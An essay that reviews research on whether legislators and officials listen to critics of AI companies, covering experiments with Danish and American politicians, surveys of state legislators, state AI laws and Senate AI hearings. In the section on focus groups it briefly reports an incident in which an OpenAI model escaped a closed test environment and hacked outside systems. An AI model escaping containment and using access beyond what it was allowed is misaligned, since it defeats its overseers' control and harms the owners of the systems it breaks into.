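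Taking a public position probably makes politicians discount opposing opinions more. In a further experiment, Butler and Dynes asked some American adults to explain their position on an issue before judging someone else's. These people were much more likely to discount an opposing opinion. Politicians explain their positions as part of their job, so a critic may have a better chance with a legislator who has not yet spoken publicly about AI.

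### Politicians reading evidence

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) tested whether evidence that officials can check for themselves persuades them regardless of what they already believe. They invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take part, and 954 did.

Some of the councillors saw the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two fictitious schools, 107 and 32 at one and 47 and 9 at the other. The second school had the higher proportion of satisfied parents, at 84 per cent, but councillors had to work this out from the numbers. Other councillors saw similar figures for road maintenance. When the suppliers had neutral names such as "School A" and "School B", between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference.

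Baekgaard and colleagues gave other councillors the same figures but labelled the suppliers "public" and "private". Danish politicians have long argued over the role of private companies in public services. Councillors whose views most favoured the correct answer now found it 84 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 per cent for those whose views most opposed it. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, and members of the Danish public showed a bias of similar size.

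In another experiment, the councillors compared two providers of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its supporters and its opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the correct answer and found it more often when given more rows, while those who disliked it hardly improved. When the public provider was better, the gap also grew, but the change was not statistically significant.

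These results fit partisan motivated reasoning better than reasonable discounting. A councillor who has good reasons to think that public schools are usually better might let that belief influence the answer. Baekgaard and colleagues consider this explanation less likely, because they told the councillors to judge only from the figures in front of them. The experiment did not vary who supplied the figures, so it cannot show how much a critic's identity would add to the bias.

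Asking politicians to give reasons seems to increase the bias. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, showed similar figures about care for the elderly to 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public, and told some of them that they would have to justify their answers. Members of the public who were told this relied less on their prior views, while politicians relied more on theirs. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, having to justify an answer made politicians examine the information more carefully, so lack of effort was not the cause. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have more to lose by seeming inconsistent. They surveyed the 889 councillors in the same weeks as Baekgaard and colleagues ran their survey, and approached the same people, so the two surveys do not independently confirm the bias.

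American officials did better in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), which presented state and local policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats, but in either case officials moved towards the evidence in both their beliefs and their policy preferences. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) reran Lee's code and obtained almost exactly the published results. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show whether a new group of officials would behave the same way.

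A newer experiment had similar results. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, political scientist Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe showing 232 elected local officials in the United States evidence about public policies. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from a single small study or a news story. The policies included rent control and cash assistance, which liberals tend to favour, and stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy, which conservatives tend to favour. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Ideology still had some influence, since conservatives found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive.

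The Danish and American findings are compatible because the two studies set different tasks and measured different things. The Danish councillors had to do arithmetic, and a councillor who liked the wrong answer could stop after seeing which number of satisfied parents was larger. The American officials received conclusions that others had already drawn. The difference in measurement matters because officials can learn from evidence without coming closer to agreement. If a Republican and a Democrat both move one point towards the evidence, both have learned from it, but they are still as far apart as before.

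A critic of an AI company might therefore do better with a clear finding supported by several studies than with raw test results. That makes the source more important again, because an official who accepts a conclusion without checking the figures has to trust whoever drew it. The American experiments also concerned policies that get less national attention than AI does now, and none of the officials had donors or party leaders watching their answers.

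### Six emails about AI

The largest of these experiments on real policymakers was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They worked with a non-partisan think tank that specialises in AI, and every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators.

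Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions and assigned them at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls that only introduced the organisation. In each pair, one version presented AI as a matter of economics and international competition, and the other as a matter of ethics and social effects. The economic story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethical one was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

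The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30 per cent. Either way, the difference between stories and expert information was too small to show that either worked better.

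These are relative increases. For example, if 10 per cent of offices had responded to the control emails, a 34 per cent increase would mean that 13.4 per cent responded to the story. A good story can improve critics' chances of getting a legislature's attention, but most offices will probably still not respond.

Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical emails attracted as much engagement as the economic ones, regardless of party. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams is the kind of case that harms critics raise, while people who want AI to develop faster often raise competition with China. If legislators had already decided to ignore harms critics' concerns in 2021, the ethical emails should have attracted less engagement.

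The experiment did not test responses to harms critics themselves, because all the emails came from the same non-partisan think tank. A legislator who clicked on the Williams story might have deleted it if an activist group had sent it. Offices also responded more to emails with information about AI than to emails about the think tank's background.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff could not assign these characteristics at random, so other differences between the states may explain the pattern. If better-staffed legislatures do respond more, critics will find it hardest to reach the ones that have the least information of their own.

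A click shows attention but not belief. An opponent of regulation might click to prepare a reply, and a staff member might click without telling the legislator. The emails also arrived when few states had dealt with AI and policymaking on it still appeared bipartisan. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff have since surveyed state legislators to study how that might change (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026).

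Experiments can also measure votes. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. The results showed what voters thought but gave no argument about the merits of the spending, so a legislator who cared only about re-election would have had reason to use them. Evidence that a district is worried about AI may affect a vote in the same way, even when evidence about AI itself does not.

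Colleagues may also influence legislators. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, about an experiment in a Southern state legislature, where he worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He met about 75 legislators to brief them about bills on the agenda, choosing at random which information each one received. According to the centre's account of this research, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. An AI critic who convinced one well-informed legislator could therefore influence many others who had never heard of the critic.

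### Changing the messenger on AI

Experiments on AI have more often varied the message than its source. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both. They recruited a representative sample of 2,142 Americans and gave most of them a short text about AI and the environment, delivered by either a scientist or a journalist. The positive text claimed that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels. The negative text compared AI's energy use to that of whole countries. A control group received no text.

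Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively, and raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points on a similar scale. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, including attitudes to subsidies and preferences for household appliances with AI. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, which could easily be a coincidence given the number of outcomes.

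This is good evidence that the difference between a scientist and a journalist matters little to the public on this subject, but weak evidence about critics with a known leaning. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers had similar reasons to believe both messengers. Neither was known as a friend or an enemy of the industry or had anything obvious to lose, so neither could surprise readers by speaking against their usual side or their own interests. A fairer test of the theory would have compared an environmental campaigner with the head of a company that builds data centres.

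Heads of AI companies did appear as messengers in a less rigorous study. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to rate a script about AI risk as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

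For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The new script was much more persuasive. A real event may be more convincing than a famous person's warning, but the focus groups cannot establish this because Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and changed other arguments between the two rounds. Participants in the July groups supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the executives' failure to convince conservatives of the danger did not reduce support for the rules.

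The executives' warnings look like statements against interest, but conservatives may have seen them as marketing, disliked the three men, or rejected the claim itself. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising the public in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers belong to organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and several had reason to hope that warnings of extinction would work. Their study varied only the message, but it suggests that risk critics are at a disadvantage with the public whoever speaks for them.

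### From health care and climate change to AI critics

None of these experiments gave policymakers the same criticism of an AI company from both a sceptic and an optimist. The case for an optimist's advantage therefore relies on results from other topics and other people, and some of those results apply better here than others.

Butler and Dynes found their result in real officials and on several kinds of issue, so it should apply to AI with little change. Officials who oppose a critic's conclusion will probably think less of the critic. This affects sceptics and optimists equally when they ask for the same thing. Officials may still think better of optimists on average, because optimists tend to ask for less.

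The advantage of an unexpected speaker is a less certain guide. It depends on listeners knowing what to expect from the speaker, which a party label tells them at once. Few legislators could say whether a computer scientist is an optimist about AI, and critics who first have to explain that they are optimists may sound as if they are making excuses. Hawley's criticism of the industry resembles the experiments more closely than Narayanan's does, because a Republican who attacks technology companies under a Republican president is visibly departing from his party's leadership. If officials respond to Hawley, they may be responding to party rather than optimism.

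Members of the public are also an imperfect substitute for politicians. The Danish councillors misread unwelcome figures about as often as other Danes did, which is some reason to generalise from the public to politicians. But the two groups reacted in opposite ways when they had to justify themselves, as politicians do in a public hearing. A surprising witness might have more effect in a private meeting, where a senator can change their mind without an audience. Berinsky's result after a week is another reason for caution, because a bill can take months to reach a vote.

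A direct test would need many participants. Suppose that 60 per cent of officials accepted a criticism from a sceptic and 69 per cent accepted it from an optimist, the same gap that Berinsky found between his Democratic and Republican sources. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 440 officials for each critic, or 880 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Congress, with 535 members, is too small. The state legislatures are large enough, but about one in eight of the offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed would have to answer. If half of each group read the criticism under a Republican's name and half under a Democrat's, researchers could also learn whether party matters more than optimism.

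## Surveys: whom legislators and officials say they listen to

Researchers have also asked policymakers directly whose advice on AI they value. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues followed up the email experiment by inviting 7,355 American state legislators to complete an online survey. Offices in 44 states sent 129 responses, a response rate of about 2 per cent.

### Seven groups in order of importance

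Respondents ranked seven groups by how important it is for policymakers to listen to them about AI. The groups were private companies, academic researchers and think tanks, civil society and advocacy groups, members of the public, the federal government, international bodies such as the United Nations, and the media. Respondents ranked them three times, once for AI policy in general, once for AI's ethical and social effects, and once for national security and economic competitiveness.

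The parties disagreed most about companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. If answers follow a bell curve, this means the average Republican ranked companies higher than about five in six Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight than Democrats to members of the public, and less to international bodies.

On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked academics second on average and Republicans ranked them third. But on more specific questions, both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social effects and third on security and competitiveness.

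Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part. With groups that small, the true gap over companies could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations, so the disagreement is real but its size is uncertain. The general difference over academics is much less certain. It was barely statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 21 comparisons (seven groups ranked three times). The agreement on specific questions is also uncertain, because a sample this small could hide a real gap of a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

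Another problem is the low response rate, though surveys of American policymakers rarely get a high one. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* got 441 responses to 8,485 questionnaires in 2017, about 5 per cent, while 39 per cent of Danish councillors took part in the experiments by Baekgaard and colleagues. The state legislators who answered the AI survey resembled their colleagues in sex and length of service, but 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf, and the people who answered were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't.

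Most Republicans were concerned about AI's risks despite their regard for companies. Asked to choose between two statements, 70 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Only 8 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves with little oversight. The parties differed more over remedies. Formal regulation had the support of 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred monitoring and incentives. A critic of AI's harms could therefore have found a sympathetic audience in both parties and lost many Republicans only when proposing formal regulation.

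Legislators can also have good reasons to rank companies highly without believing everything they say. Crawford and Sobel's theory implies that a legislator who wants light rules can learn more from a company that wants them too. A legislator may also think that businesses should have a say in laws that affect them.

The survey categories are too broad to separate sceptics from optimists. Narayanan, an optimist critic, and Bender, a sceptic, are both academics, so a legislator who ranked academics second might have wanted to hear from either. Many critics who focus on AI's harms work for advocacy groups instead, but Jacobson and colleagues do not report a comparison between the parties for those groups.

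### Colorado, Idaho and Illinois

Jacobson and colleagues studied how legislators behaved when considering a bill by examining votes, testimony and speeches on AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. Colorado passed two of the laws, a year apart.

The 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, but contained no means of enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against.

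The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group to develop policy. Six academics gave evidence, more than any other kind of witness, and all favoured restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition technology. The bill won more Republican support than the insurance bill, including from some of that bill's vocal opponents, even though it was stricter.

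The academics may have helped by giving Republicans a source that neither party regarded as an opponent. But the bills differed in other ways that could also explain the votes:

- The insurance bill regulated private businesses, while the facial recognition bill restricted public bodies.
- Insurers opposed the first bill together. Clearview, founded in 2017, had little experience of lobbying, and its customers did not rally behind it. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs even encouraged a pause.
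- Racial discrimination dominated the insurance debate, but was only one of several concerns about facial recognition.

Academics may also be more willing to testify for a bill that already has a good chance of passing. With only two bills that differ in so many ways, nobody can work out how many votes the professors won. To find out, researchers would need to compare many similar bills, some with academic witnesses and some without.

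The facial recognition case counts against the idea that policymakers always dismiss harms critics. The academics testified about the technology's effectiveness and bias, which are typical concerns of sceptics and harms critics, and some Republicans voted for what the academics wanted.

Idaho's 2019 law covered pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters initially argued that the software let racial bias into the courts, and their bill required proof that it was free of bias. One representative denied that such bias existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys testified that the existing bail system's unfairness was a real problem, while algorithmic bias was only a theoretical one.

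The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then shifted to transparency, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed in committee, its supporters dropped the requirement to prove the software was free from bias but kept public access to information about it. An overwhelmingly Republican legislature passed this version unanimously. Largely the same people made both arguments, so a change of speaker cannot explain the change in support. Legislators either found transparency more convincing or preferred the weaker demand.

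Legislators had reason to discount some of the speakers in Idaho. Jeff Clayton, who helped to draft the bill, ran a trade organisation for bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. His side won despite his obvious financial interest in restricting the software. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a group more often allied with Democrats, described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The example interested legislators who had previously opposed the bill. They may have cared more about a problem in their own state than about the politics of the person describing it.

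Clayton's role also shows that policymakers can listen to business without listening to AI companies. A company threatened by AI can be one of the technology's most effective critics, because it may already have lobbyists and allies in the legislature.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. It passed with support from both parties and from representatives of the Chamber of Commerce. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it contained no enforcement provisions.

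Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was shallow. Democrats may have seen notification as a first step, while Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid stricter rules. A critic whose mild proposal passes easily may have persuaded fewer legislators than voted for it. All the cases concern bills that became law, so we can learn little from them about critics whose bills failed.

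### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost a year after the state legislators received their invitations. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed officials before and after the release. They drew random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials from CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials for researchers. In 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and 504 did so in 2023.

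In one year, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Different people answered each year, and ChatGPT's release was not the only event between the surveys, but opinions clearly moved quickly. State legislators may also have changed whom they listen to.

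Hatz and colleagues found that just over half of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, which probably makes them more dependent on whoever advises them. The researchers did not ask which sources officials trusted. The parties agreed more about AI's likely effects than about what to do, much as the state legislators had.

### Federal policymakers and their aides

Members of Congress and their aides depend heavily on outside expertise. The Brennan Center cites a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, non-partisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with their access. On AI, the shortage may be worse for Republicans. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer for its article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that technical talent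 was scarce, "especially on the right". If so, some Republicans may listen to companies because they have few other experts to call.

The federal surveys from 2026 mostly come from consultancies and news organisations, which explain less about their methods than academics do. The largest is by Penta Group, a consultancy that sells research on policymakers to companies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 per cent of Penta's 2,060 respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That put AI on a par with experts and web searches. The figure was 30 per cent among Republicans and 23 per cent among Democrats.

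When an aide asks a chatbot whether a criticism of AI companies is fair, the answer comes from one of those companies' products. Critics of the industry also use chatbots, as Senator Sanders's staff did for his report on jobs. The Penta figures need to be read cautiously, however. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) states that the sample included "key opinion formers" as well as policymakers and staff, and does not explain how Penta found them.

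The same respondents were not hostile to regulation. When asked which areas most needed more federal rules, 51 per cent put AI in their top three. Cryptocurrencies came second, with 34 per cent.

Congressional aides gave similar answers to CNCT Capitol Pulse, whose results appear on the website of HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional staff. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported that 96 per cent of Democratic aides and 77 per cent of Republican aides thought government, rather than private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. Another report in the series found that about 57 per cent of aides in each party supported a mix of federal and state rules, at a time when President Trump wanted to exclude the states. HillFaith does not say how many aides responded or how they were selected. If the results are sound, many Republican aides gave survey answers that differed from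 their own president's position.

Aides who want regulation do not necessarily expect it. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill April Edition* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, only 11 per cent thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, while 43 per cent thought it was likely to pass online protections for children. These surveys are small; Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents.

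### Comparing officials with the public

Public distrust of AI companies is widespread and crosses party lines. *National AI Toplines* (2025), an online poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, found that 12 per cent trusted the companies to give safety adequate priority and 70 per cent distrusted them. Among Republicans, 58 per cent distrusted them. Opinion is similar abroad. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which 21 per cent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

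No survey has put the same question about companies to officials and the public, but three of them asked related questions and reported the answers by party:

| Who answered | View of companies | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Companies should regulate themselves | 0% | 8% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Congressional aides | Private industry should be the first to regulate AI | 4% | 23% | HillFaith |
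| Likely voters, 2025 | Companies can be trusted to give safety adequate priority | 8% | 18% | Demand Progress |

Republicans in every group were more likely to favour companies, but even among Republicans only a minority did. Most legislators who ranked companies highly as sources to listen to were unwilling to leave the rules to them.

University researchers rank high with both officials and the public. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Respondents most trusted university researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists were also among the leading choices. One person in five trusted nobody. The comparison with legislators is weakest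 for non-profits, because Jacobson and colleagues offered no such category, and a non-profit researcher could have fallen under either think tanks or advocacy groups.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI's current abilities. The 15 per cent with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. If the same is true of officials, companies may find it easiest to persuade the many officials who feel poorly informed. But people who described themselves as experts or worked in technology were also more open to companies' involvement, so teaching officials about AI would not necessarily make them more sceptical.

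Trust in government depends partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The legislators' survey was taken while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats in it were somewhat more inclined than Republicans to listen to the federal government. The same legislators might reverse that order today, even if they had learned nothing new about the quality of the government's advice.

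### What people trust and what influences them

Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) reports on a survey by the public affairs firm DCI and the polling company Victory Phones. They questioned 400 people from their own list of more than 20,000 influential people in Washington, by phone, email and text. Of those questioned, 75 per cent regularly used social media, but only 9 per cent trusted it more than any other source. More than half thought it had overtaken traditional media in shaping politics and policy. Only 4 per cent had high confidence in the accuracy of AI-generated news and policy information, although two-thirds of their organisations used AI tools.

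A critic may therefore reach policymakers through channels that few of them would call trustworthy. Officials may also respect academics but rarely hear from them. According to CARMA, a communications firm, chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in media coverage of AI but were among the least trusted sources, while academics were the most trusted.

Officials also have reasons to give respectable answers. A legislator can safely say that policymakers should listen to professors, but few would admit to listening mainly to donors. Even an honest legislator may not know what changed their mind, particularly if an aide summarised the arguments without naming the people who made them. Jacobson and colleagues asked whom policymakers *should* listen to, so their results are closer to a statement of principle than a record of whom policymakers meet. Witness lists and lobbying records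 are better evidence of who gained access to them.

The best survey's age limits what it can show as much as its wording does. Legislators read an explanation of AI with examples such as spam filters, medical diagnosis and factory automation, then answered questions about facial recognition, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The questionnaire did not mention chatbots. A Republican who ranked "private companies" highly in early 2022 could have been thinking of insurers, car makers or local employers, and few respondents would have had firm opinions about OpenAI or Anthropic. The survey is good evidence that the parties differed over business as a source of advice, but it cannot establish how either party now regards the companies that build frontier AI.

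## Who is consulted: hearings, written comments, cited research and money

Researchers can check what legislators say in surveys against public records. Congress publishes the names of its witnesses, federal agencies post the comments people send them, and companies have to disclose how much they spend on lobbying. These records contain much less evidence of whether policymakers believed what they heard.

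### Witnesses in Congress from 1960 to 2018

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the most comprehensive study of congressional witnesses, though it is not about AI. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, and sorts the witnesses by the organisations they came from. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25 per cent. Businesses and their trade associations supplied about 17 per cent, and think tanks and universities together about 8 per cent. Researchers' share grew gradually, but by the end of the period Congress was hearing from only about a fifth as many people as in the late 1970s.

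The committee chair decides who testifies, although the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day. Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited larger shares of federal officials, researchers and corporations when a hearing did not concern a specific bill. Once they had a bill, they turned more to labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help to predict whether the bill can pass. A critic with good research therefore has the best chance of an invitation early on, before the chair has taken a position, while one who speaks for many voters or workers has a better chance later.

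Ban and colleagues also counted certain keywords in House transcripts to estimate how much "analytical information" (statements about a policy that evidence could prove wrong) each kind of witness gave. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap was modest, about 32 keywords in a typical 1,900-word testimony, and a keyword count does not measure whether a statement is true. In a later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues add that witnesses give less analytical information when a committee is more polarised.

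Party also affects the choice of witnesses. When the president and the House majority were from different parties, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share who were researchers rose by about 2 points. The fall in officials was concentrated on issues the president had stressed in speeches. Committees were apparently turning away knowledgeable people because of whom they worked for, a form of source discounting that benefited outside researchers.

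Researchers can also lose their place at hearings for reasons unrelated to their reputation. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which produced some 750 reports, according to Transformer. A new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Two House committees had relied on the office especially heavily, and researchers made up about 7 per cent of their witnesses on average. Ban and colleagues found that this share fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees after the office closed. The office's staff had helped the committees find suitable scientists, and the same reform cut the committees' own staff.

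Only two committees were in the affected group, so other changes in those committees may explain part of the fall. But they probably invited fewer scientists because they had lost the people who knew whom to invite, since nothing suggests that scientists became less credible in 1995. A critic of AI companies may also go uninvited because a committee has no one who knows to invite them.

### Six Senate hearings on AI

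The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, with Senator Blumenthal in the chair. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony and described the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. The main text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. The appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses and a more varied set of affiliations:

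| Affiliation | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Technology industry combined with academia or ethics research | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Other academics | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
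| Government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Thirteen of the 21 have a past or present industry connection, but they include several of the industry's best-known critics. Marcus is a capability sceptic, and Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is a risk critic. Mitchell, a harms critic, used to work at Google, and Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, has criticised the company's approach to safety.

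Risk critics had particularly good access. Bengio and Russell were two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, and both had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The third was Amodei, who also warns about the dangers of AI. Of the 21 witnesses, only Marcus was best known for doubting AI's abilities. The invitations fit Salvaggio's complaint that lawmakers have listened to the existential risk movement far more than to sceptics.

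Leach identified three assumptions that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

Another shared belief was that nobody can stop AI, which made some alternatives seem infeasible. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause, but said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared AI development to a gold rush.

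The last belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, made strict regulation seem un-American. Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned senators not to adopt Chinese rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, to avoid hindering innovation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce its political system and wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets. A critic who asks for a general slowdown has to overcome these beliefs before senators consider the evidence of danger.

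Leach's quotations show that senators and companies often spoke alike, but not that the senators got these ideas from the companies. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally used it at the third. The most extravagant claim about AI's benefits that Leach quotes came from Russell, a critic, who estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach coded the transcripts alone, starting from theories about how powerful groups shape what others believe, and reports examples rather than counts. A second reader with different expectations might have noticed more occasions when senators challenged the industry.

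Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a framework that would require companies to obtain licences for their models and would create a body to oversee them, yet Leach also argues that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider slowing AI development or limiting companies' power. Blumenthal rejected a pause because he thought it would not happen, which is a political judgement rather than one about the credibility of Bengio or Russell.

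Russell's estimate may help explain why risk critics got a better hearing than capability sceptics. Risk critics agreed with the companies and most of the senators that AI would be extremely powerful, but disagreed about the consequences. Marcus, a capability sceptic, had to dispute that shared belief.

Blumenthal said that the testimony had influenced him. *Hearings on the Hill* quotes him telling witnesses in September 2023 that he could tie his framework's proposals to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others who have testified before". Chairs usually thank witnesses for being helpful, so the remark is weak evidence of influence. It also doesn't show whose comments mattered, because several witnesses favoured more oversight and a proposal that matched Altman's testimony could also have matched a critic's.

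### Senator Schumer's forum and a hearing in 2026

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors in September 2023, with guests including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests, but that number includes Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had left those posts long before.

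The Daily Beast found only three researchers, ethicists or advocates for users on the list. One was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who could equally have been counted as an industry representative. The others were Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley who had publicly complained that the forum included too few academics. Labour leaders also attended, including the heads of the screenwriters' union and America's largest federation of unions.

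Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The Daily Beast that the guest list signalled whose voices Congress took most seriously. The organisers may also have invited famous guests to draw attention to a new initiative.

Some senators distrusted the guests because of their business interests. Hawley, a Republican, called it "ridiculous" to let "monopolists" tell senators how to regulate them, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that senators could submit questions only in writing. The companies had the best access, but their presence gave both senators a reason to attack the whole process.

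The Senate's witness lists changed under Republican control. In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses came from industry: a health-care AI company, a robotics company and Siemens's industrial software division. None came from a company that builds frontier AI.

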